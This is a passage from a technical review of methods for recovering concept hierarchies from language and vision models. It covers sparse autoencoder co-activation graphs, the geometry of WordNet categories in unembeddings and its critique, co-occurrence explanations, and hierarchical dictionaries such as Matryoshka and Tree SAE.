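Counting over patches instead of pictures can reverse an arrow, even when the pictures and the model stay the same. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of cars with visible wheels and 50 pictures with a distant bicycle but no car. "Wheel" is active on all 100 pictures that activate "car", but "car" is active on only 100 of the 150 that activate "wheel", so counting over pictures makes "wheel" the parent. Now suppose each car fills 40 patches, 6 of which show wheels, and each bicycle's wheels fill one patch. "Car" is active on 600 of the 650 wheel patches (92 per cent), but "wheel" is active on only 600 of the 4,000 car patches (15 per cent), so counting over patches makes "car" the parent.

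To check the graph's edges, Wittenmayer and colleagues showed people the pictures and image regions that most strongly activated each feature in a pair. They used 990 pairs from the graph and 110 unconnected pairs as a control, and intended five people to rate each pair from "not at all related" to "fully related". People rated most pairs from the graph as mostly or fully related. This is evidence that the edges are not random, but the ratings don't show what the relation is, since even a cow and a field are related. A language model, GPT-5.5, then judged the direction of the arrows. For pairs whose features were consistent and related, it agreed with the graph 79.79 per cent of the time, so by this measure about one in five of those arrows is doubtful.

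The names of the nodes give only limited support for the edges. Wittenmayer and colleagues name a child by adding its direction to those of its parents and finding the closest word in CLIP. This helps with very specific features, whose own directions may contain only the details that distinguish them from the parent. But if an edge is wrong, this method also pulls the child's name towards the wrong parent, which makes the edge look more sensible.

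Grandien and colleagues found a clear case of an edge from shared context. A feature automatically named "asheville" responded mainly to birds flying against an open sky, and its children included birds, plants and the moon. Counts of how often two features fire together cannot alone show whether a third feature, such as one for open sky, explains the whole association. Causal discovery methods try to determine this.

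### A knowledge graph of a biology textbook

Restricting the graph to a single subject can reduce accidental edges. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, did this with the textbook *Concepts of Biology*. They took features from two Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 features each, for layers 20 and 21 of the language model. For contrast, they used textbooks on world history and geology, which have a similar general style but cover different subjects.

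They first removed features that were almost inactive on the biology text, along with the least frequent fifth of features in each layer. They ranked the rest by how much more characteristic each was of biology than of the other two books, and by how concentrated it was in particular chapters or subchapters. From the top 30,000, they removed features that had no description or captured only surface form. An automated judge then received each remaining feature's description with example sentences from all three books. It assessed whether the concept was visible in the biology sentences, belonged to that part of biology, and fitted there better than in the comparison texts. The features that passed became the nodes.

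To build the co-occurrence graph, Winnicki and colleagues count a feature as present in a sentence if its highest value on any word exceeds a threshold set for that feature. It is present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in at least one sentence there. They then measure the association between features *a* and *b* with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of units containing both by the number containing at least one:

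$$J_{ab} = \frac{n_{ab}}{n_a + n_b - n_{ab}}$$

Each feature's strongest connections become edges. The index largely corrects for features that are almost always active. In the earlier example, the unrelated feature *u* scores 192/96,008, or 0.002, and the true parent 190/1,010, or 0.19. But the parent would score only 0.20 even if it were active on all the child's inputs, because it is so much more frequent than the child, whereas two near-duplicates could score almost 1. The index therefore favours concepts of similar breadth that occur together. It is also the same in both directions, so the graph maps associations rather than a hierarchy.

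To identify how two features are related, Winnicki and colleagues have an automated labeller compare sentences that contain both features with sentences that contain only one. For example, the sentences behind an edge between "yellow" and "national parks" are mostly about Yellowstone, so the connection comes from a place name rather than the colour of parks. Such a label makes the edge easier to interpret, but it describes a relation in the text that the model may not represent.

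### Following features from one layer to the next

The same study also draws a graph with arrows between layers, using a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives. A transcoder instead reads the activation at one point in the model and predicts what the model will add to it afterwards, using a few active units out of a large set. The one in this study has about 16,000 units and covers the step from layer 20 to layer 21. For an activation *x* in the earlier layer, it computes

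$$t = \text{ReLU}(Rx), \qquad \widehat{\Delta x} = Wt$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Row $r_k$ of the matrix *R* is the pattern to which unit *k* responds, and column $w_k$ of *W* is what the unit adds when it is active. These patterns are hard to read directly, so Winnicki and colleagues compare them with features from the dictionaries on either side. For feature *a* in layer 20 and feature *b* in layer 21, the evidence for an arrow on one token is

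$$E_{ab} = g_a\, g_b \sum_k \max(0,\, d_a \cdot r_k)\; t_k\; \max(0,\, e_b \cdot w_k)$$

The factors $g_a$ and $g_b$ are each 1 if the corresponding feature is active and 0 otherwise. The direction $d_a$ comes from the first dictionary's decoder and $e_b$ from the second dictionary's encoder. Suppose both features are active, $d_a \cdot r_k$ is 0.5, the unit's value $t_k$ is 2 and $e_b \cdot w_k$ is 0.4. The unit then contributes 0.4 to the arrow. If either feature or the unit is inactive, the unit contributes nothing. The arrow's weight in a sentence is the sum of the evidence over that sentence.

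This is more specific than counting because it identifies a route by which one feature could affect another, but it does not establish that the effect occurred. Unit *k* may be active mainly because of features other than *a*, and *b* may be active because the relevant information was already in the residual stream. The formula also omits any route by which one feature suppresses another. Winnicki and colleagues accept that the arrows are not a unique causal account of the model, and they suggest measuring the contributions more directly in later work.

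A single sentence can produce too many arrows to read, so related features are merged into larger nodes. A group stays unmerged if it contains an active arrow between two of its members, because merging would hide that arrow.

### How well the graph matches the book

The main test was whether the co-occurrence graph would recover the organisation of the textbook. When Winnicki and colleagues laid out the sentence graph as a map, features active in the chapters on inheritance, biotechnology, the endocrine system and the respiratory system gathered in different areas. Four subchapters on the respiratory system overlapped within one area but had different centres. The scores for graphs built from units of different sizes were:

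| Score | Counting by sentence | By paragraph | By subchapter | By chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter alignment | 2.005 | 2.190 | 1.109 | 0.995 |
| Subchapter alignment | 0.849 | 0.836 | 0.226 | 0.247 |
| Edge weight within a chapter | 0.870 | 0.811 | 0.575 | 0.230 |
| Distance ratio | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.849 | 0.983 |

The alignment scores measure how much a feature's group in the graph reveals about the chapter or subchapter where the feature mainly occurs. They use a scaled form of mutual information in which 1 is not a perfect score, so a score can be as high as 2.190. The share of edge weight within a chapter is easier to interpret. In the sentence graph, 87 per cent of the edge weight connects features that occur mainly in the same chapter. The distance ratio compares distances between features from the same chapter with distances between features from different chapters, and a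 value below 1 means that features from the same chapter are closer together.

Counting over whole chapters gives much weaker results, with only 23 per cent of the edge weight inside a chapter. This makes sense because one sentence about lungs in a chapter on evolution is enough for a lung feature to count as present there. Counting over smaller units keeps more information about which concepts belong together.

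The graph follows the topics of the book, but the procedure makes this outcome more likely. The filter selects for features concentrated in particular chapters, which tend to occur with others from the same chapter. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the filter uses chapter divisions, though they did not use them to lay out or cluster the graph. The structure could also come from the book itself. "Lung" and "trachea" appear in the same sentences, so a graph of the book's words might recover its chapters without a language model. The researchers do not compare their scores with those of such a graph, or of one built from unfiltered features. They give readable examples from the transcoder graph but do not measure its accuracy.

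### Grouping features by their explanations

Winnicki and colleagues merged features into larger nodes using a hierarchy based on the features' written descriptions rather than on co-activation. They converted each description into a list of numbers with a text embedding model, which gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They then divided the features into smaller and smaller groups with similar descriptions and wrote a summary for each group.

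In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) use descriptions in a similar way for a whole dictionary. Their program, Concept Explorer, lets people browse 36,864 features from layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small language model. For each feature, they collected the 16 passages that activated it most strongly and had GPT-5 mini write a short explanation. They then used a text embedding model to turn the explanations into numbers and HUMAP to arrange them on maps at several levels of detail.

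HUMAP connects each explanation to its closest neighbours and takes random walks along the connections. The explanations that the walks visit most often become landmarks on a coarser map, each representing the region around it. A person can select a landmark to see its region on a more detailed map. One landmark opened into 20 features for symbols and markers, which formed smaller groups for programming tokens, placeholders and list separators. This helps people find features in a large dictionary, but the method chooses landmarks because they are well connected and doesn't require them to be more general than the features in their regions. Marcílio-Jr and Eler demonstrate the program with examples and do not measure whether the groups match anything in SmolLM2.

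There are good reasons to doubt that they would. The activations affect the map only through the 16 passages for each feature. GPT-5 mini describes some aspect of those passages, and the embedding model determines which descriptions are close. Both models learned from human writing, in which corgis are associated with dogs, so they could arrange the labels sensibly even if SmolLM2 represented the two concepts far apart. Similar wording can also hide differences. Marcílio-Jr and Eler list 17 punctuation features, and nearly all have explanations about the ends of sentences. The map cannot show whether these features are active on the same full stops or on different kinds, but a simple co-activation count would help to settle this.

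In many cases, GPT-5 mini also seems to have mistaken highlighting in the prompt for part of the text. Marcílio-Jr and Eler gave it passages with double angle brackets around the token that activated the feature, and 16 of the 21 features they list under "Markers" have explanations that describe text inside double angle brackets. One explanation describes the brackets as a way to disguise full stops in web addresses, although the address probably contained an ordinary full stop that the prompt had highlighted. Some of these features may respond to real brackets. But where the explanations describe the highlighting, the embedding model would place them together regardless of what the features had in common.

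This kind of map depends little on the features themselves. If someone randomly shuffled the finished explanations among the features, the embedding model would still receive the same texts. Apart from any randomness in HUMAP, the map would have the same clusters and levels, and only the feature numbers attached to the points would change.

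## Reading a hierarchy from the geometry of word representations

The directions of features, which are ignored when counting how often features fire together, may also contain a hierarchy. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) represents each concept as a vector and predicts that the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's vector is perpendicular to the parent's vector.

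### A vector for "animal"

The proposal concerns the last step of a language model, where the model turns an activation into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the activation at the final position after the last layer, and $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token *y*, a fixed list of numbers the model learned for that token. Their dot product is the token's score.

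The predictions depend only on these products, so they don't settle which word vectors are perpendicular. If we doubled every word vector along one axis and halved every activation along it, the predictions would stay the same but the angles would change. Park and colleagues therefore need a rule for choosing the angles. They take it from earlier work by three of them, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). Under this rule, concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, should be perpendicular. They call the resulting product a causal inner product and estimate it by whitening the word vectors:

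$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

This subtracts the average word vector, then rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions.

A vector $\ell$ for "animal" should make animal words more likely when someone adds it to the activation, but it should not make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". Adding $\ell$ raises the score of word *y* by $\ell \cdot g(y)$, so every animal word must have the same product with $\ell$. Words for other things should have a product of zero. Park and colleagues set the length of the vector so that the shared product equals its squared length, $\lVert\ell\rVert^2$. They then prove that, if such vectors exist for a parent and a child,

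$$\ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}) = 0$$

In a three-dimensional example, let animal = (2, 0, 0), dog = (2, 1, 0) and cat = (2, −1, 0). The difference between dog and animal is (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to the animal vector, and so is the difference between cat and animal. If the words "dog" and "cat" have the same vectors as their concepts, adding the animal vector raises both scores by 4. Each word becomes about 55 times as likely relative to a word whose score does not change, and the odds between "dog" and "cat" stay the same. If the animal vector were tilted to (2, 0.5, 0), it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog". Adding it would raise "dog" by 4.5 and "cat" by only 3.5, which would multiply the odds of "dog" against "cat" by about 2.7.

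Siblings also resemble each other, because both contain the animal vector. The cosine similarity of dog and cat is 3/5, or 0.6. The word "cat" has a product of 3 with the dog vector, which conflicts with the requirement that other words have a product of zero. Moving the two to (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0) would remove the overlap, but then the siblings would be perpendicular. Park and colleagues do not expect a trained model to meet the conditions exactly.

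They derive three predictions about perpendicular directions. A parent should be perpendicular to the difference between two of its children, so animal should be perpendicular to dog minus cat. The difference between two parents should be perpendicular to the difference between two children of one of them, so animal minus plant should be perpendicular to bird minus mammal. In a chain of three concepts, the step from the first to the second should be perpendicular to the step from the second to the third. They also predict that a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, should form a polytope, a solid with one concept at each corner.

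### The test on WordNet

To estimate a concept's vector, Park and colleagues start from a list of words that belong to it. If $g_w$ stands for the vector of a word drawn from the list at random, they compute

$$\tilde g_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(g_w)}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(g_w)\rVert}, \qquad \ell_w = \big(\tilde g_w \cdot \mathbb{E}(g_w)\big)\,\tilde g_w$$

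The first formula averages the words and turns the result away from the directions in which the words differ from one another, which makes their products with the vector as equal as possible. The second sets the vector's length. A category has few words compared with the number of dimensions, so a direct estimate of the covariance would be poor. Park and colleagues use a standard correction called shrinkage, which mixes this estimate with a covariance that is equal in all directions.

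The researchers took the lists from WordNet. For each concept, they collected the words below it in the hierarchy, along with their plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms. They kept only concepts with at least 50 of these words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, the predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They report largely similar results for LLaMA-3-8B, a model from Meta.

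They first estimated each concept's vector from 70 per cent of its words and tested it on the other 30 per cent. On a scale where a perfect member of the category scores 1 and an unrelated word scores 0, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. The word lists and the estimation procedure had not changed, so the original result depends on which vectors belong to which words.

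Concepts that are close in WordNet had similar vectors. After shuffling, siblings became nearly perpendicular, but parents and children stayed similar because their lists still shared words. Similarity between siblings is therefore better evidence of learned structure than similarity between parents and children.

Park and colleagues also calculated what adding a parent-level difference would do to the model's predictions. The table gives the average change in the log-odds between pairs of words, with the standard deviation across pairs:

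| Difference added | Effect on those two concepts | Children compared | Effect on the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal and reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal and food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete and player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The average effects on the children are small, but individual pairs vary. A log-odds change of 1.22, which is one standard deviation in the first row, multiplies the odds by about 3.4. The vectors alone determine all these numbers, because the addition comes after the last layer and has the same effect on the log-odds in every context. The table is therefore another measurement of the same geometry, not a test of how the model uses a concept in its earlier layers.

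Finally, they measured the cosine of the angle between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. It was close to zero, as predicted, and far from zero when a random concept replaced the parent. But when they shuffled the word vectors and used the full lists, the parent's vector and the difference were still perpendicular.

### Made-up categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that the same geometry appears for meaningless categories. They make this argument in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post that they later published as a blog post at the ICLR conference. They built five lists of about 100 random objects each, one beginning with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Using the original code on Gemma-2B, they found plots much like those for animals, with similar right angles and polytopes. Replacing the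 trained word vectors with random ones also gave the same patterns. In the abstract, they call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

Suppose a list has *n* words, no more than the number of dimensions, and their vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Write the vectors as the rows of a matrix *G*, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of *n* ones. Then

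$$v = G^{\top}(GG^{\top})^{-1}\mathbf{1} \quad\text{satisfies}\quad Gv = \mathbf{1}$$

so *v* has a product of exactly 1 with every word on the list, whatever the words are. Dividing *v* by its squared length gives a vector $\ell$ whose product with every word is $\lVert\ell\rVert^2$, as the definition of a concept vector requires for the words in the category. It is also the point closest to the origin on the flat surface through all the words, and the estimator approaches this point as the shrinkage becomes weaker.

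For example, let toaster = (3, 0, 0), penguin = (0, 1, 2) and jelly = (2, 2, −1). The vector (1, 1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with each, and its squared length is also 3. If we treat this vector as a category and toaster as its child, the difference between child and parent is (2, −1, −1). The dot product of that difference with (1, 1, 1) is zero, so toaster passes the test meant to detect a hierarchy.

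The same happens with any child whose words all come from the parent's list. The child's vector is a weighted sum of its own words, with weights that add up to 1. Each of those words has a product of $\lVert\ell_{\text{parent}}\rVert^2$ with the parent's vector, so the child's vector does too:

$$\ell_{\text{parent}}\cdot\ell_{\text{child}} = \lVert\ell_{\text{parent}}\rVert^2$$

Subtracting $\lVert\ell_{\text{parent}}\rVert^2$ from both sides gives the predicted right angle. The derivation requires only linear independence and the fact that one list contains the other. Golechha and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of six letters. They call the first three "bleggs" and give each blegg a subtype with a made-up name. After whitening, the letters are perpendicular, and the predictions hold for these invented categories.

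Whitening can't make all the word vectors in a real vocabulary perpendicular, because there are far more words than dimensions. Gemma-2B, for example, has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues argue that most of the vectors will be nearly perpendicular anyway, since the cosine between random directions in *d* dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.02 for Gemma-2B.

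This second argument explains some of the predictions better than others. If all concept vectors are nearly perpendicular, a parent will be nearly perpendicular to the difference between its children, and the differences between separate pairs will be nearly perpendicular too. But if a parent and child have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference is −0.71, not zero. High dimension alone would therefore make the main prediction fail, as it did when Park and colleagues chose a parent at random. The prediction succeeds for meaningless categories because their word lists are nested.

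The polytopes are weak evidence for a similar reason. Any four points that do not lie in one plane form the corners of a triangular pyramid, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane.

Another part of the objection is less convincing. Golechha and colleagues found that words for joy had products near zero with the vector for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative products. But the proposal predicts zero for words outside a category, and "bliss" is not a kind of sadness. Still, one cannot use such a vector to tell the opposite of sadness from something unrelated, which limits its use for steering.

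### What the held-out words add

Nested lists alone could produce right angles, so Park and colleagues repeated the test on a random 70 per cent of each concept's words. They drew each sample separately, so some of the words used for "mammal" were missing from the sample for "animal". The cosine stayed close to zero with the real word vectors but moved to about −0.2 with shuffled ones.

A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Suppose the shuffled word vectors are all perpendicular and equally long, so each concept's vector is the average of its sampled words. On average, 30 per cent of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample, and those words have a product of zero with the parent's vector. If the parent has *r* times as many words as the child, the cosine is approximately

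$$\frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{r - 0.4}}$$

which is −0.19 for *r* = 3. The shuffled result is thus what one would expect if the words a parent's vector had not been fitted to had nothing in common with it. The real result stays near zero because the missing words do fit: an animal word outside the sample has about the same product with the animal vector as one inside it.

The objection doesn't remove all the evidence. The right angle is uninformative when the parent's list includes every word of the child, but the held-out test shows that words in a WordNet category do share a direction. The right angle adds only that the children have this direction to about the same extent. If mammals were much more strongly "animal" than fish, the angle would not be 90 degrees, even if animal words as a whole stood out from the rest. The plots of random objects include no held-out test. In a comment under *Intricacies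 of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reader noted that the original animal figure has the same weakness, because the plotted mammal words had helped to determine both axes. A direct comparison would fit a vector to some of the random objects and test it on the others, and the shuffled control suggests that the vector would fail.

Even so, this method checks a hierarchy rather than finding one, because the researcher supplies the categories and knows from WordNet which is the parent. In principle, the geometry could give the direction of an arrow between two categories, since if $\ell_p \cdot \ell_c = \lVert\ell_p\rVert^2$ then the child's vector must be at least as long as the parent's. In the toy case, animal has a squared length of 4 and dog of 5. But a vector might be longer only because its word list is shorter. This happens even with random words, because averaging fewer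 unrelated vectors cancels out less of each.

Park and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder may struggle to separate "animal", "mammal" and "bird" into different dictionary features because their directions overlap. They suggest representing "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" instead, and researchers have since designed dictionaries around this idea.

### Where the shared directions come from

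Even if the categories do share directions, the model may have acquired them simply by learning which words appear near each other. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, developed this explanation mathematically. They start from an observation about text: words that are closer together in WordNet tend to occur near each other more often. For words *i* and *j*, let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their frequencies and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding them in the same short stretch of text. The strength of their association is

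$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

The association between two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 if they do so twice as often. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in the WordNet tree.

Word2vec, a method that learns one vector per word from the words that appear near it, produces vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce this table of associations. The main directions of these vectors are therefore the table's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns a positive or negative number to every word, and multiplying it by the table only rescales it. Its eigenvalue measures how much that pattern of numbers contributes.

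Take Nava and Wyart's example of seven words: "organism" above "plant" and "animal", with "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". They fitted the curve $1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$ to the associations at distance *d*. Filling a table of seven rows and seven columns from that curve gives these leading patterns:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words on the same side | 3.47 |
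| Plant branch against animal branch | 2.71 |
| "Flower" against "tree" | 1.80 |
| "Bird" against "fish" | 1.80 |

The remaining patterns have eigenvalues of 1.72, 1.20 and 1.07. The splits follow from the symmetry of the tree. Every other word is as far from "flower" as from "tree", so a pattern with +1 on one and −1 on the other cancels out everywhere else and keeps its shape. The same holds for the two main branches. The split between plants and animals has a larger eigenvalue because it gives more related words the same sign. Nava and Wyart prove that, in any complete binary tree where association is positive and falls with distance, the leading split at a higher fork has an eigenvalue at least as large as those of the leading splits below it. The vectors thus separate broad categories before narrow ones, although word2vec receives no information about categories.

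To test this on real text, they sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each top word, and compared the predicted patterns with those in word2vec vectors. The patterns matched much better than they did after the words were shuffled. The same was true of Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, with or without whitening. This answers part of the earlier objection, because the pattern appears without whitening and so can't be caused by it.

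Nava and Wyart then repeated the parent-child test, using separate samples of 70 per cent of the words for each concept. Vectors built only from their fitted curve gave cosines close to zero for true parents, much like the vectors from Gemma-2B, while shuffled parents gave clearly different values. Even without noise, the angles were not exactly 90 degrees. They conclude that word statistics can produce this geometry without a hierarchy-specific mechanism in the model.

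The artificial vectors in that last comparison have the hierarchy built in, because the curve assigns each pair of words an association based on their distance in WordNet. The comparison therefore shows that right angles would follow if association depended only on distance in the tree. The word2vec test is stronger evidence that real text is close enough to this condition to matter, but it measured the order of the splits, not the angle between parent and child. It also used a favourable set of words, excluding those with several meanings among the candidates and those that Gemma splits into several tokens.

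It is also unknown how Gemma-2B acquired its geometry. Nava and Wyart have a theory of word2vec, but they acknowledge that extending it to the training of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, is an unsolved problem. As with the "pool" grouping, a direct test would be to train a model on altered text and see whether the geometry changes accordingly.

### Trees across layers

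All these results concern the output word vectors, which the model uses only after its internal computation has finished. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) note this limitation and also that the method handles only single-token concepts, so it cannot place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". They therefore study multi-token names in the intermediate layers, using linear maps from the representation of a specific concept to that of a more general one. These maps have to be learned from known pairs, so this method also starts with a hierarchy that someone has supplied.

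In *MindCraft*, Tian, He and colleagues (2025) build trees from the layers without a taxonomy. They change one word in a sentence, such as "powerful" to "powerless" in "You are a powerful leader making decisions", and follow the difference through the model. At each layer, they compare the two sentences' value vectors for the final token. A value vector is the incoming activation multiplied by a learned matrix $W_V$, and it contains the numbers that attention can copy from that position.

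They first use a singular value decomposition to split $W_V$ into separate directions, each with a number $\sigma_i$ for how strongly the matrix amplifies it. For the value vector *v* and directions $u_i$, they compute

$$C = \big[\langle v, u_1\rangle\sigma_1,\ \langle v, u_2\rangle\sigma_2,\ \dots\big]$$

Tian and colleagues keep the ten largest entries by magnitude and set the rest to zero. If the cosine similarity between the two sentences' lists falls below 0.9, they treat the concepts as separated, and the first layer where this happens is the branching layer. The earlier the branching layer, the closer to the root of the tree the pair splits. Tian and colleagues prefer these lists to the raw value vectors because they consider them more stable. In their definition, however, the $u_i$ are directions on the input side of the matrix, whereas *v* is its output. Using the incoming activation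 in place of *v* would give the value vector's actual coordinates.

In a medical example, replacing "metformin" with "insulin" or "diabetes" with "hypertension" produces an early branch, while replacing "March" with "July" produces a later one. In a story about an exam, changing "good" to "bad" produces an earlier branch than changing a mark from 99 to 100. Tian and colleagues interpret this as the model separating important concepts before minor ones. The order is plausible, but it ranks word changes by when they affect the end of the sentence. "March" is not a kind or part of insulin, and no reference hierarchy gives a correct place for the pair.

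Part of the shape also comes from the method. When only an earlier word has changed, the final token enters the first layer with the same vector in both sentences, so the similarity between the two vectors is exactly 1. It can fall only after attention carries information from the changed word to the final token. A late branch may therefore mean that this information arrived late, as the first letter did in the earlier spelling task, even if the model distinguished the two words at their own position from the start.

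The 0.9 threshold, an angle of about 26 degrees, can also give groups that do not fit a tree. Suppose concept B is 20 degrees from both A and C, and A and C are 40 degrees apart. A and C have separated, but neither has separated from B, so the pairwise comparisons do not determine which branch B belongs to.

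## Training dictionaries that contain a hierarchy, and scoring the result

Absorption can remove the evidence of a hierarchy before anyone looks for parent and child features. Since 2025, several groups have changed how they train dictionaries so that the dictionaries keep general features alongside specific ones. Some of these dictionaries also record which feature is the parent of which.

### Nested dictionaries

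Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The features have a fixed order. The smallest dictionary consists of the first $m_1$ features, the next of the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full set. Each dictionary has to rebuild the activation without the features that come later in the order, and the loss adds up all the errors:

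$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i\Big) \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of feature *i*, $d_i$ is its direction and *b* is an offset. Training also uses a small extra term that revives features that are never active.

A small example shows why this discourages absorption. Let the activation be $f_1$ for most dogs and $f_1 + f_2$ for corgis, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The inner dictionary has one feature, "dog", and the outer one adds "corgi". If "dog" is active on corgis, the inner dictionary rebuilds $f_1$ and misses only $f_2$, so its squared error is 1. If "corgi" has absorbed "dog", the inner dictionary has no active feature on a corgi, and its squared error is 2. The outer dictionary rebuilds the corgi activation exactly in both cases, so only the inner dictionary's error differs.

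The nested loss protects a general feature only from features outside the smallest dictionary that contains it. If "animal" and "dog" are both in the innermost dictionary, they always appear in the sums together, and "dog" can still absorb "animal". One remedy is to draw the dictionary sizes at random for each training batch, so that any two features sometimes fall on different sides of a boundary. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed and random sizes, and used fixed sizes for their main experiment because they scored slightly better.

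The inner dictionaries are small, so some hedging also returns. In the earlier example with a single feature, a fifth of the inputs showed other dogs and 5 per cent showed corgis, and the "dog" feature tilted about 13 degrees towards "corgi". If we add a second feature that specialises in corgis and nest the two dictionaries, the total error is

$$E(\theta) = 2 \times 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

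The tilt now adds twice as much to the loss on other dogs, because it worsens the reconstruction in both dictionaries, but it helps on corgis only in the inner one. The loss is lowest at a tilt of about 7 degrees, so nesting roughly halves the tilt without removing it.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with a tree of 20 features, in which a child could occur only with its parent. In a plain dictionary, the parent features were inactive whenever their children were active. In the nested dictionary, they stayed active, and the learned directions were close to the true ones. However, it helped that the nested dictionary was trained to match the true average number of active features, about 1.23, which nobody would know for a real model.

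They then looked at a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 features, the matching feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature. A nested dictionary with 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", but it also kept a general feature that was active on all female names, including those two.

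The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features in five nested dictionaries, the smallest of which had 2,048. With 40 features active per token, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary. The nested dictionaries needed one feature per letter on average, instead of three. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and they took about 50 per cent longer to train.

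### A tree inside the dictionary

A nested dictionary orders features but does not record which specific feature belongs under which general one. Tree SAE, from Cao and colleagues, records these links, starting with a stricter definition of parent and child that has two conditions.

The activation condition, which the co-activation recipe also uses, requires the parent to be active on nearly all inputs that activate the child. Cao and colleagues show that this is not enough, using a feature that is mostly active on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It had three children under this condition. Two were active on narrower groups of time words, but the third was active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", which also weakly activated the time feature. Weighting the counts by how strongly the child activates, as Wittenmayer and colleagues do, would not remove this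 edge, because the weak activation is in the parent.

The reconstruction condition therefore compares directions. For a parent *p* and child *c*, the score is

$$S(p, c) = \min\big(d_c^{*} \cdot d_c,\ d_c^{*} \cdot d_p\big)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the two features' directions and $d_c^{*}$ is the direction of the child's concept in the model's own activations. Cao and colleagues estimate $d_c^{*}$ with a linear probe that separates the tokens that activate the child from all other tokens. Both features have to point partly along this direction for the score to be high.

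In the dog example, the direction for corgis is $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. If "dog" points along $f_1$ and "corgi" along $f_2$, both products are 0.71, and so is the score. An unrelated feature perpendicular to both would score 0 as a parent, even if it were active on every corgi. The activation condition is also needed, because if "corgi" has absorbed "dog" and points along $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the score is still 0.71 even though "dog" is never active on a corgi.

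Tree SAE builds the first condition into the dictionary. Its features sit on two or four levels, and each feature has either one parent on an earlier level or no parent. A gate sets a child to zero whenever its parent is inactive:

$$z_c^{*} = \begin{cases} z_c & \text{if } z_p^{*} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss has the same form as the nested one. The first level must rebuild the activation alone, then the first two levels together, and so on. This encourages the parent to carry the general part of a concept and the child to add the rest. Cao and colleagues give a proof that the gate and the loss together align the parent's direction with the child's concept, but they acknowledge that trained trees still contain pairs that fail the reconstruction condition.

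The tree also has to change during training, because a child whose parent is rarely active has little to learn from. Periodically, the program adds up the reconstruction error on the inputs that activate each parent. It then divides the children among the parents to maximize the smallest error per child. For example, if two parents have errors of 12 and 6 and there are three children, the first parent gets two and the second gets one, so both have an error of 6 per child. The program moves only children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens.

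Cao and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 24,000 features on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. For each proposed pair, they checked whether the parent and the child were both among the five features closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAE had substantially more such pairs than plain, nested or matching-pursuit dictionaries. It had about as little absorption as the nested dictionaries and reconstructed the activations better. Siblings were active together less than 3 per cent of the time, which suggests that they cover different cases of the parent. However, many features were never active, which the researchers attribute to the rigid tree. The test of pairs also favours Tree SAE because it measures a property it was designed to produce.

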